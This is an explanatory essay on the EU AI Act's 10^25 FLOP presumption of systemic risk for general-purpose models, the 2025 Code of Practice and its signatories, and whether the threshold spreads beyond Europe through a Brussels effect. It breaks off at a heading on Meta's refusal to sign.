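# The Brussels effect and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: does the 10^25 FLOP threshold spread without a treaty?

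## What are the 10^25 FLOP line and the Code of Practice?

The European Union adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act, a binding regulation, in June 2024. Much of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Its fifth chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those underlying ChatGPT or Claude, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. If training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, explains in practical detail how a developer can meet those duties.

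Many of the companies that train models on this scale are American or Chinese, but the Act still applies to them if they place a general-purpose model on the EU market. Article 2 covers every provider that does so, wherever it is based, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Scholars call the spread of EU rules beyond EU territory the "Brussels effect", and it is an open question whether the 10^25 line is spreading this way, without a treaty. The answer depends partly on whether the question is about the number or the duties, because EU law sets them out in different places and a company or foreign legislature could adopt one without the other.

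### Training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to produce a model. It measures the amount of computation, not its speed, so a slow cluster of chips running for a year can perform as many operations as a fast one running for a month.

Developers can estimate the total before training starts. Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. In a dense transformer, every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes part in processing every token. Passing a token forward through the network costs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. To learn from the token, the computer must then work backwards and calculate how each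 parameter should change. This takes about four more operations per parameter, because the backward pass involves two calculations, one for the parameters and one for the network's intermediate values, and each costs about as much as the forward pass did. Two plus four gives the usual rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters, whose developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

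6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This model exceeds the 10^25 FLOP line by 80 percent. A model of this size crosses it at about 8.3 trillion training tokens. Training on 8 trillion tokens would have used 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the line.

The rule is a rough estimate that leaves out some smaller computations, mainly those that grow with the length of the text the model handles at once. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the parameters in use. The legal threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so later stages add to the first. If the developer of the 8-trillion-token version used another 10^24 operations for further training, the total would reach 1.06 × 10^25 and the model would cross the line. The accounting method can therefore determine whether a model near the threshold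 crosses it, but hardly matters for a model at ten times the threshold.

### From compute to legal status

The 10^25 line applies only to general-purpose AI models. Under the definition in *Article 51*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the provision, such a model must be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, and others must be able to integrate it into their systems. Because that definition is hard to measure, the Commission added a numerical threshold in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines gives the criterion as training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with an ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. The Commission compares this to the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset.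 That is consistent with the rule of thumb, by which such a model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

The 10^23 figure is only indicative. A model above it may fall outside the definition if it does just one thing, such as speech transcription or image upscaling (examples given by Freshfields, another law firm), and a model below it may still qualify if it is general enough. The Commission proposed 10^22 in its draft guidelines and raised the figure tenfold in the final version. It could do so easily because the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The 10^25 threshold has more legal force because the legislature wrote it into the Act.

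The 10^25 FLOP threshold appears in the second paragraph of *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text. Under the first paragraph, a general-purpose model counts as one with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to judge with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute is therefore used as evidence of capability, because a developer can calculate it in advance and no one has to agree on a benchmark first.

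The 10^25 FLOP threshold is an imperfect stand-in for "the most advanced models" because it stays fixed while the most advanced models change. As training runs grow, more models pass the threshold without being near the frontier, while better algorithms allow capable models to stay below it. Three provisions deal with this mismatch, two of them case by case and one by changing the number.

The provider can contest the presumption. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. For the invented model above, the two weeks would probably start before training ended, since the developer would already know the planned size of the model and the dataset. With the notification, the provider may submit arguments that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific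 characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider. According to the Commission, if the argument is accepted, the provider is freed from the extra duties only from the moment it learns of the decision. If the argument is rejected, the duties count from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that does nothing while it waits is taking a risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts. It must apply the criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only with new reasons. A developer that trained our invented model on 8 trillion tokens to stay under 10^25 FLOP would have avoided the presumption and the automatic notification that follows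 from it, but the Commission could still have designated the model.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. It would do so by a delegated act, which changes specified parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. There are proposals to change the threshold, but in the July 2026 text it remains at the original 10^25 FLOP.

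The 10^25 threshold is therefore a default, since providers can rebut the presumption for models above it and the Commission can designate models below it. A foreign law that copied the figure without allowing rebuttal or designation would cover a somewhat different set of models.

### The duties on each side of the line

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, large or small. Each provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give this to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way of recognising when rights holders have reserved rights over their works. It must also publish a summary of the content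 used for training, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before placing the model on the market.

For systemic-risk models, Article 55 adds four duties, which appear in full in Osborne Clarke's copy. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm;
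- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure.

Open-weight developers, who let anyone download and run their models, can take on more than these four duties when they cross the line. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from documentation duties and from appointing a representative, provided that they publish the parameters and the information needed to use the model. Systemic-risk models get none of these exemptions, so an open-source developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on up to three other duties along with the four in Article 55.

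Article 55 does not specify how much a company must do to comply. It contains no list of dangerous capabilities and no definition of an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, so a company's lawyers may not be able to tell from the text what its engineers should do. The legislature left that detail to a code of practice.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to chair working groups, and they wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Nearly a thousand people attended the opening meeting. The chairs published three drafts, took comments on each from companies, civil society groups and academics, and held separate workshops with model developers. Most of the chairs worked at institutions outside the EU, including universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. If American companies turn out to follow practices that resemble the Code, this may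 be partly because the drafters took up ideas already current in those companies and the research community around them, and not only because of European influence.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) matches the Code's three chapters to articles of the Act. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form that providers can use for the documentation Article 53 requires. The Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy required by the same article. Both chapters are open to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter concerns Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models.

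That third chapter is by far the longest, and it is the one that concerns the 10^25 line. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how the company will identify, analyse and reduce systemic risks, what level of risk it will accept, and who in the company is responsible. The signatory must address four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It then evaluates each model for these risks, applies safeguards, and sends the AI Office a Model Report with the results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The chapter also covers protecting the model's parameters from theft and reporting serious incidents.

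The Code turns Article 55's requirement to "assess and mitigate" into documents that an official can ask to see, the framework and the model report, neither of which the article mentions by name. The Code is therefore the source of the practices most likely to be visible outside Europe, such as publishing a framework or reporting on a new model's dangerous capabilities. The Act sets the 10^25 FLOP threshold that determines which developers are expected to follow them.

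### Signing and complying

Signing the Code is optional and does not guarantee that a provider complies with the law. Under Articles 53 and 55, a signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets its obligations, while a provider that does not sign must show the European Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of meeting the same obligations. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Most of the large American developers have signed, though xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

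Signing the Code has no effect on the threshold. If the developer of the 1.8 × 10^25 model refuses to sign, the presumption still applies, the developer still has to notify the Commission, and all of Article 55 still binds it once the model is on the EU market. If a start-up with a model at 5 × 10^24 signs, its model does not become a systemic-risk model, and the Act allows the start-up to limit its adherence to the Article 53 matters unless it expressly asks to join the full Code. The signatories also cannot agree among themselves on a different number, because only an amendment to the Act, by delegated act or new legislation, can change it. A company that joins the Code accepts a method of working without endorsing 10^25 as the right place to draw a line, so treating signatures as support for the threshold would overstate how far it has spread.

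The legal force of the Code became somewhat clearer in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. It was unclear what this meant, but on one reading, providers who had never signed would also have had to meet the Code's standards. The amending text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deletes that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55, taking into account the opinion of the member states' AI Board, and publishes its assessment. Both the Commission and the Board had already assessed the 2025 Code favourably. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity.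 Such a presumption exists in EU product law, where authorities presume that a company following an official European standard complies with the obligations the standard covers. Signatories of the Code get no such presumption, and the Commission can still find that a company followed the Code but fell short of the Act.

The Omnibus otherwise left the rules described here unchanged, including all of Articles 51 to 55. It is best known for postponing rules to December 2027 and August 2028, but those rules cover high-risk AI *systems*, such as software for sorting job applications, not general-purpose models.

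### The timetable

The experts' final text of the Code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act, and the Commission's guidelines followed on 18 July. The duties of Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for the next twelve months the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them. It used the year for what the AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues, and it promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

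The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so by December 2026 the duties had been law for sixteen months and enforceable for four. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office says that the dialogues are still its first choice. It reserves formal measures, up to fines and the withdrawal of a model from the market, for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

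Providers that placed a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. A model released in Europe in June 2025 may therefore be well above 10^25 FLOP and not yet have to meet the Article 55 duties, while a successor that the same company released that September had to meet them from its first day on the market.

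## What is a Brussels effect, and how could one spread a compute threshold?

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to models on the EU market. A developer that follows them in other countries does so for its own commercial reasons, or because another government has legislated. The best-known theory of how this happens comes from Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that the EU can set rules for much of world commerce without treaties or other governments' cooperation, and a 2020 book of the same name expanded the argument. On this theory, companies adjust to EU rules without agreeing with the EU or being threatened by it. They would often prefer another rule, but losing European customers would cost them more than adjusting.

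*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that the theory has become a claim that Europe's rules deserve to prevail. Bradford's articles are mainly about how rules spread, and one can ask whether a threshold has spread without deciding whether it is good.

### Bradford's five conditions

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014), a shorter version of the original article, sets out five conditions for a Brussels effect. The first is that access to the EU market must be worth more to a company than the cost of adjusting to EU rules. This depends on the company's own sales there as well as the size of the market. When the EU regulated recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars, American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, hardly reacted, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers with large European sales adjusted.

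The EU also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials with the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them, if necessary by barring those companies from the market. A large economy without this capacity cannot turn its size into influence.

A jurisdiction's rules must be strict to spread abroad without a treaty, because a company that meets the strictest rule it faces will usually meet the laxer ones too. In Bradford's account, the United States set the world's standards for consumer and environmental protection this way until the 1980s, and then the EU overtook it.

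The target of the rules must be inelastic, which means that it cannot escape them by moving. European consumers stay in Europe, and anyone who sells to them must follow European rules. Capital is more mobile, so if the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could move their business to another financial centre.

Finally, the company's production or conduct must be non-divisible, meaning that the company cannot easily do one thing in Europe and another elsewhere. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. In 2001 the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which the American authorities had already cleared. This ended the deal everywhere, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, as when Google had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe. Often it is cost, as with Dow Chemical,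 which made all its production comply with the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever the product was sold. By contrast, film distributors can sell DVDs with different region codes, and an employer can pay different minimum wages in different countries, so EU rules on such matters tend to stay in Europe.

A large market alone cannot produce a Brussels effect, because each condition rules out a different way for a company to avoid applying EU rules worldwide. If the market were small, the company would leave it. If the regulator were weak, the company would ignore the rules, and if another country's rules were stricter, it would follow those. If the target of the regulation were mobile, it would relocate. A company with none of these options complies in Europe, but it can still do as it likes elsewhere unless splitting its business is impossible or too expensive.

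### Company practice and foreign law

Bradford calls companies' voluntary compliance with EU rules outside the EU the *de facto* Brussels effect. The *de jure* effect occurs when other governments write similar rules into their own law. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already bears the cost of EU rules gains if its domestic competitors have to bear it too, and may lobby its own government for similar rules. Often, though, companies change their practices without any change in foreign law.

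Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* counts the extraterritorial reach of EU law as one kind of Brussels effect, distinct from imitation by foreign legislatures. In Bradford's narrower sense, that reach is only a precondition for a Brussels effect. An American developer that evaluates a model because it sells that model in Europe is obeying a law that binds it. Its conduct becomes evidence of a Brussels effect in this sense only when it does the same for models or customers that EU law does not reach.

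### The data-protection precedent

The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which took effect in May 2018 with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a finding that 58 percent of popular websites offered American users the GDPR's rights to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. It also counts six countries that adopted similar rules, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand.

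Facebook's response shows how a company can apply even a rule like this one to only some of its users. Until 2018, all its members outside the United States and Canada had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which would have brought them under the GDPR. According to Reuters' *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach* (2018), the company rewrote its terms so that only its European users, about 370 million, kept that contract. This put about 1.5 billion members in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America outside the regulation within a few weeks of its taking effect. LinkedIn made the same change.

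Facebook said it would still offer everyone the same privacy controls and settings as Europeans. The other members lost the ability to complain to the Irish data protection commissioner or to sue in Irish courts. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher at University College London, told Reuters that the company would also have more freedom in handling some of their data, such as browsing history. The settings therefore reached more people than the enforceable rights behind them. An AI developer could similarly run the same safety tests for every market while answering to a regulator only in Europe.

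The GDPR is also a weaker precedent for foreign legislation than it looks. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, points out that other countries had a practical reason to match it, because doing so helped keep data flowing to and from the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung saw no comparable incentive in the draft AI Act, which had few provisions that would reward countries for equivalent rules.

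Companies could also spread a threshold by lobbying. According to *Brussels Effect*, the Cato Institute's review of Bradford's book, American technology firms first worried about the GDPR's costs and later pressed Congress to use it. But Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme, for which researchers had shown that company practice led to foreign law.

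### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted for AI

Charlotte Siegmann, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI published their report in August 2022. They analysed the Commission's April 2021 draft, which had no chapter on general-purpose models and no compute threshold. Legislators added a category for such models after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The report therefore contains no forecast about 10^25 FLOP, but it can help to predict whether duties like those in Article 55 would spread.

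Siegmann and Anderljung restated non-divisibility as a comparison of profits. Suppose that a company has already made a compliant product for Europe. It will offer the same product elsewhere if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F₂ − D

R₁ is the compliant product's revenue outside the EU, and V₁ is the running cost of keeping it compliant there. R₂ is the revenue from a separate version that ignores EU rules, V₂ and F₂ are the running and one-off costs of making that version meet other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. The one-off cost of complying with EU rules is left out because the company has already paid it. EU rules are therefore more likely to spread when compliance has a high one-off cost and a low running cost abroad, and when customers abroad do not mind the compliant product.

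The duplication cost, D, depends largely on how early in development the two versions have to split ("early forking"). If a rule changes what data a developer may train on, the developer needs a separate training run for each version. If it only requires a notice that the user is talking to a machine, the developer can show the notice to European visitors and change nothing else. Similarly, to comply with a European rule on driver assistance, Tesla reduced Autopilot's functions in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

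Their predictions about company practice differed by requirement:

| EU requirement, as drafted or planned | Expected spread through company practice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | Mostly unlikely | Companies would keep the product out of Europe; a broad ban on manipulation might be an exception |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Likely for some products, but weak | A notice is easy to confine to Europe, unless customers elsewhere come to expect it |
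| Quality of training data | Possible | Changes come early in development, but a demand for European data would force companies to split |
| Risk management and monitoring after release | Plausible | Setting up the process is largely a one-off cost, though wider use may need more staff |
| Human oversight | Less likely | Staff costs can grow with the number of users, and a company may be able to add oversight in Europe alone |
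| Technical documentation | Reasonably likely | Once written, it costs little to share |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reasonably likely | Improvements often alter the underlying model |
| Liability for harm | Unclear | Researchers have little evidence that companies change their conduct in response |

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the requirements most likely to spread included risk management, documentation and cybersecurity, which resemble the current duties for general-purpose models. They also expected some effect on "foundation models", their term for large models that developers adapt to many uses, especially if compliance required changes to training. They called their conclusions tentative and based them on theory and earlier EU laws, since no company had yet had to comply.

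They suggested that the draft's requirements for risky AI might become an international benchmark, and that other jurisdictions might adopt them "even if they choose to define the riskiness of systems differently". Today, a country could copy the duties in Article 55 but decide for itself which models they cover.

### Later doubts

Bradford wrote in 2023 that AI might be the next frontier of the Brussels effect. Later scholars have mostly been less confident. Crum argues that AI applications are "far from non-divisible", because software companies and carmakers already tailor products to each market and can often swap one model for another. He expects a more fragmented industry than social media or internet search, where a few platforms dominate. He thinks a better description is "experimentalist governance", in which governments try their own rules, watch each other's results and borrow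 what works.

Crum's point is about applications, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to the general-purpose models underneath them. A carmaker can put different voice assistants in its European and American cars, and both assistants may still run on the same model. The model's developer has less room than the carmaker to offer different versions in different markets.

In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) expects the Act to have some influence, but less than the GDPR had. Some countries lack the technical and legal expertise to apply such a law, and others want to develop their own. Companies that might have lobbied for EU-style rules at home may lobby against them if they find the rules too burdensome or can limit compliance to Europe. Almada also doubts that the Act is always stricter than the alternatives, partly because the EU has limited powers over fundamental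 rights. Where the Act is not stricter, it does not meet one of Bradford's conditions for a Brussels effect.

The Act's complexity is another obstacle. Crum describes it as mostly procedural, with many standards left for later, and therefore hard to copy. Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin gives a similar explanation for why few countries have imitated it, according to *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He says the Act combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes, and even EU lawyers struggle to interpret the result. This complexity is a good reason to doubt that other countries will copy the whole Act, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will copy the threshold, because a legislature can put 10^25 FLOP into a bill in one line and ignore the rest.

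Critics also disagree about what to worry about. Crum's survey of the debate cites Asress Gikay (2024), who expects over-regulation to drive innovation out of Europe, and Almada and Anca Radu (2024), who fear that the Act could succeed abroad and spread weak protection of fundamental rights. Crum and Almada both wrote in 2025, before the Commission could fine a model developer, and both said it was too early to judge empirically.

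### Four meanings of "the threshold spreads"

Someone who says that the 10^25 line is spreading could mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

Companies might use the 10^25 FLOP threshold to sort their models worldwide. A developer would then put every model above the threshold through its heavier safety process, including models it never meant to release in Europe, and would treat models below it more lightly. A worldwide company policy containing that figure would be good evidence of this kind of spread, particularly if the company had adopted it after the EU did. So would a visible difference, outside Europe, between its treatment of models just above and just below the threshold. A policy that relied on tests of dangerous capabilities or on a different amount of compute would be evidence against it, as would a company treating all its models alike.

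Companies might instead apply the *duties* everywhere, whatever they thought of the threshold. Evidence for this would be a developer that extended its European evaluations, safeguards, security measures or reports to other markets after the EU rules appeared, and that had not planned to do so anyway. A safeguard that a company switched on only for European users would be evidence against it. Uniform practice that began before the rules would show that companies act consistently across markets, but not that the rules were the cause. A later section covers the conduct of the companies that signed the Code.

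Other legislatures might copy the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The clearest confirmation would be a foreign law with the same threshold and a drafting record that credits the EU. The record matters because, as Siegmann and Anderljung warn, governments that face the same problem may adopt similar rules independently. A different figure in a country's law, or evidence that its drafters took 10^25 from somewhere else, would refute the claim for that country.

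Other legislatures might also copy the EU's method of using training compute to decide which models carry extra duties, but choose a different threshold, say 10^26 FLOP. Again, one would need evidence that the idea came from the EU. Laws that selected companies by revenue or number of users, or models by capability alone, would be evidence against this kind of spread. Even if the EU inspired a law with a different compute threshold, the result would not be threshold harmonization, in which different jurisdictions or companies come to use the same compute level. If the foreign threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would carry extra duties in the EU but not under the foreign law.

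### Is a model non-divisible?

The argument that the threshold will spread through the market starts from the claim that large developers need to sell in Europe. There, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP presumptively carries the duties of Article 55. A developer trains a model once, so the model's training compute is the same in every market. On this argument, the developer will therefore treat it as a systemic-risk model everywhere, and the EU threshold will become the global one.

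The premise about the market is plausible. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15 percent of the world AI market, and a developer cannot avoid the Act by training its models elsewhere. But a company can stay in the European market while delaying or withholding a particular model there. Its incentive to comply also depends on enforcement, which a later section covers.

The legal premise holds unless a provider successfully contests the presumption. The premise about compute is the strongest. The hypothetical model from the previous section took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its developer cannot sell a version of it in Brazil that took only 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with that little compute would be a different and probably much weaker one. Fine-tuning a regional version would add to the total compute.

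The conclusion still does not follow. The amount of compute is a fact about the model, but EU law determines whether that amount makes it a systemic-risk model. Bradford's condition concerns what a company does, so it depends on whether the company can carry out the duties in Europe alone, which varies by duty.

Security measures are hard to limit to Europe. A thief needs only one copy of the parameters, so a company that protected its European servers and neglected the American ones would achieve little. Similarly, if testers find that a model can help someone build a weapon, that finding applies to the same model in every country. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that a company might feel compelled to fix a fault worldwide after finding it in Europe, for instance because American courts could hold that it knew of the danger. They also suggested that a company might instead separate its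 products to avoid this.

Whether a safeguard spreads beyond the EU can depend on how it is built. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, the refusals are part of the model's parameters and apply wherever that model is used. A filter that checks questions and answers is separate software, and the developer can switch it on or off according to the user's location. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of identifying European customers to be low.

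Paperwork and release dates are the easiest to divide between markets. A company can send its model report and incident reports only to the AI Office, and it can release a model in the United States while still preparing the European documents.

Even a company that carried out every EU duty worldwide might not be using the EU's threshold. If a developer has two models, one trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 10^26, and tests only the larger one heavily, its practice is consistent with any cut-off between the two, a roughly 33-fold range that includes 10^25. If it tests both heavily, it may have no compute cut-off at all. The practice of a developer whose models are all far above the threshold is even weaker evidence. Only how a developer treats models near 10^25 FLOP would show whether the threshold affects what it does.

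Bradford's condition of strictness could favor a threshold other than the EU's, because a lower threshold is stricter. If another large market set its threshold at 10^24 FLOP, a company that wanted one worldwide practice would have reason to use that figure. Bradford notes that when two countries are each stricter in different respects, companies that cannot separate their markets may end up meeting both countries' stricter rules. A developer could then apply the other market's threshold together with the EU's duties.

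Lobbying could also spread the duties without the EU's threshold. A developer with a model at 10^26 FLOP may want its competitors at home to bear the costs it already bears in Europe, and so support a domestic law with similar duties. The developer's own obligations would be the same whether that law started at 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would have reason to press for the EU's figure only if a competitor's model fell between the two.

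## Who has signed the Code, and what changes for those who refuse or sign in part?

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the full Code, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had refused to sign any of it, and no major Chinese developer had signed. These choices affect how a company proves that it complies and, at least on paper, how closely the AI Office watches it, but not which models the 10^25 FLOP threshold covers.

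### The list and its changes

The Commission publishes only the companies' names. The table below adds each company's headquarters country and a judgement on whether it has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. Few of these companies disclose their training compute, so the judgement is an inference from the models they sell. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI compete at the frontier and have almost certainly trained such a model. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI probably have too.

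| Headquarters | Probably has a model above 10^25 FLOP | Probably does not, or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI (one chapter only) | IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| France | Mistral AI | LINAGORA, Pleias |
| Italy | | Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb |
| Germany | | Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs |
| Canada | | Cohere |
| Israel | | Bria AI |
| Netherlands | | Dweve |
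| Unclear | | AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |

By this count, only seven of the 22 companies, six American and one French, have a model that the law presumes to pose systemic risk. For most of the others, the relevant chapters are Transparency and Copyright. The European Commission says a company with no systemic-risk model may still sign the Safety and Security chapter, but expects it to specify which models it will apply the measures to. The total number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of support for the duties that apply above the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

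The list has shrunk since early August 2025, when the European Commission showed 26 full signatories plus xAI. By September 2026, eight of the 26 were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA and Virtuo Turing. Three companies had joined: AI Studio Delta, LINAGORA and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators.

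Most of the departures came in the first seven months of 2026. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories at the start of February. An undated version of the European Commission's list has the same total, with 28 full signatories plus xAI. On that version, the name "re-inventa" had replaced Re-AuditIA. By 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, its list was down to the present 21.

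The Commission gives no reason on its page for any of these changes. Signatories may withdraw at any time, so a company no longer listed may have withdrawn or been removed by the Commission. No evidence confirms that small companies left before fines became possible, though the timing might suggest it. None of the eight was a major model developer, and every large American company that signed in 2025 was still listed a year later.

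### What a signature brings

A provider joins by sending the AI Office a form signed by someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. By signing, the company signals its "intent to adhere" to the Code, in the words of the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). In return, the Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether the company follows the Code.

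A company that sells a systemic-risk model in Europe and has signed the Code sends the AI Office its framework and model report, which officials compare with the Code's commitments. A company that has not signed must report the measures it has chosen and explain how they satisfy the Act.

The European Commission suggests that non-signatories do this through a "gap analysis", which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. It also warns them that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models for testing. The Commission says this is because officials will understand less about how these companies comply and will typically need more detail, including about each modification of a model after its release.

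The gap analysis makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that reject it. A company could secure its model's parameters in a way the Code does not mention, but it would probably have to explain why its method was as good. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. On that reading, refusing to sign frees a company from the Code's procedures more than from its substantive requirements.

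The Commission's promise of good faith towards signatories in the first year was a modest benefit, because the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules against anyone, as the law firm WSGR points out. Meta, which did not sign the Code, had the same twelve months without fines.

The benefit of signing could be larger now that fines are possible. When the first list of signatories came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher, for signatories and non-signatories alike, so any reduction would depend on how the Commission used its discretion in a particular case.

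Signatories can also join the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office and meant to get companies to apply the Code consistently. It first met on 30 January 2026, and its members included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*. Members coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that membership is optional but most signatories have joined. The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the chapters on Copyright and on Safety and Security, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

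For a large developer, this access may be as valuable as the lighter paperwork. The Code leaves many judgements open, such as how much risk is acceptable. Taskforce members can find out early how officials interpret the Code and argue for their own interpretation. Meta has no seat on the Taskforce because it did not sign.

### What a signature does not bring

Signing the Code does not create a separate contract that the Commission can enforce. The Act allows fines for breaching the Act or for failing to cooperate with the Commission's investigations, but adds no fine for breaking a promise made in the Code. A signatory that skips one of the Code's measures is still judged on whether it has met its duties under Articles 53 and 55. It loses its easiest way of proving that it has, but in principle it can use other evidence.

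Signing the Code also does not commit a company to future versions. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and the European Commission says it will invite signatories to sign any updated text.

Signing the Code does not protect a company from investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the full Code, yet both received formal requests for information in 2026 after security incidents involving their models. The AI Office sent the requests after judging the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission's questions to the two companies were still the lead story in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) in late November.

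Several signatories made clear that they did not endorse the rules. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said that the company would sign but remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. He objected in particular to departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the possible exposure of trade secrets, according to TechInformed. Nanna-Louise Linde, Microsoft's head of European government affairs, wrote that the Act would benefit from simplification. The American government had also criticised the Code. The signatories' reservations fit Bradford's account, in which companies adjust to EU rules without having to agree with them.

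### Meta's refusal

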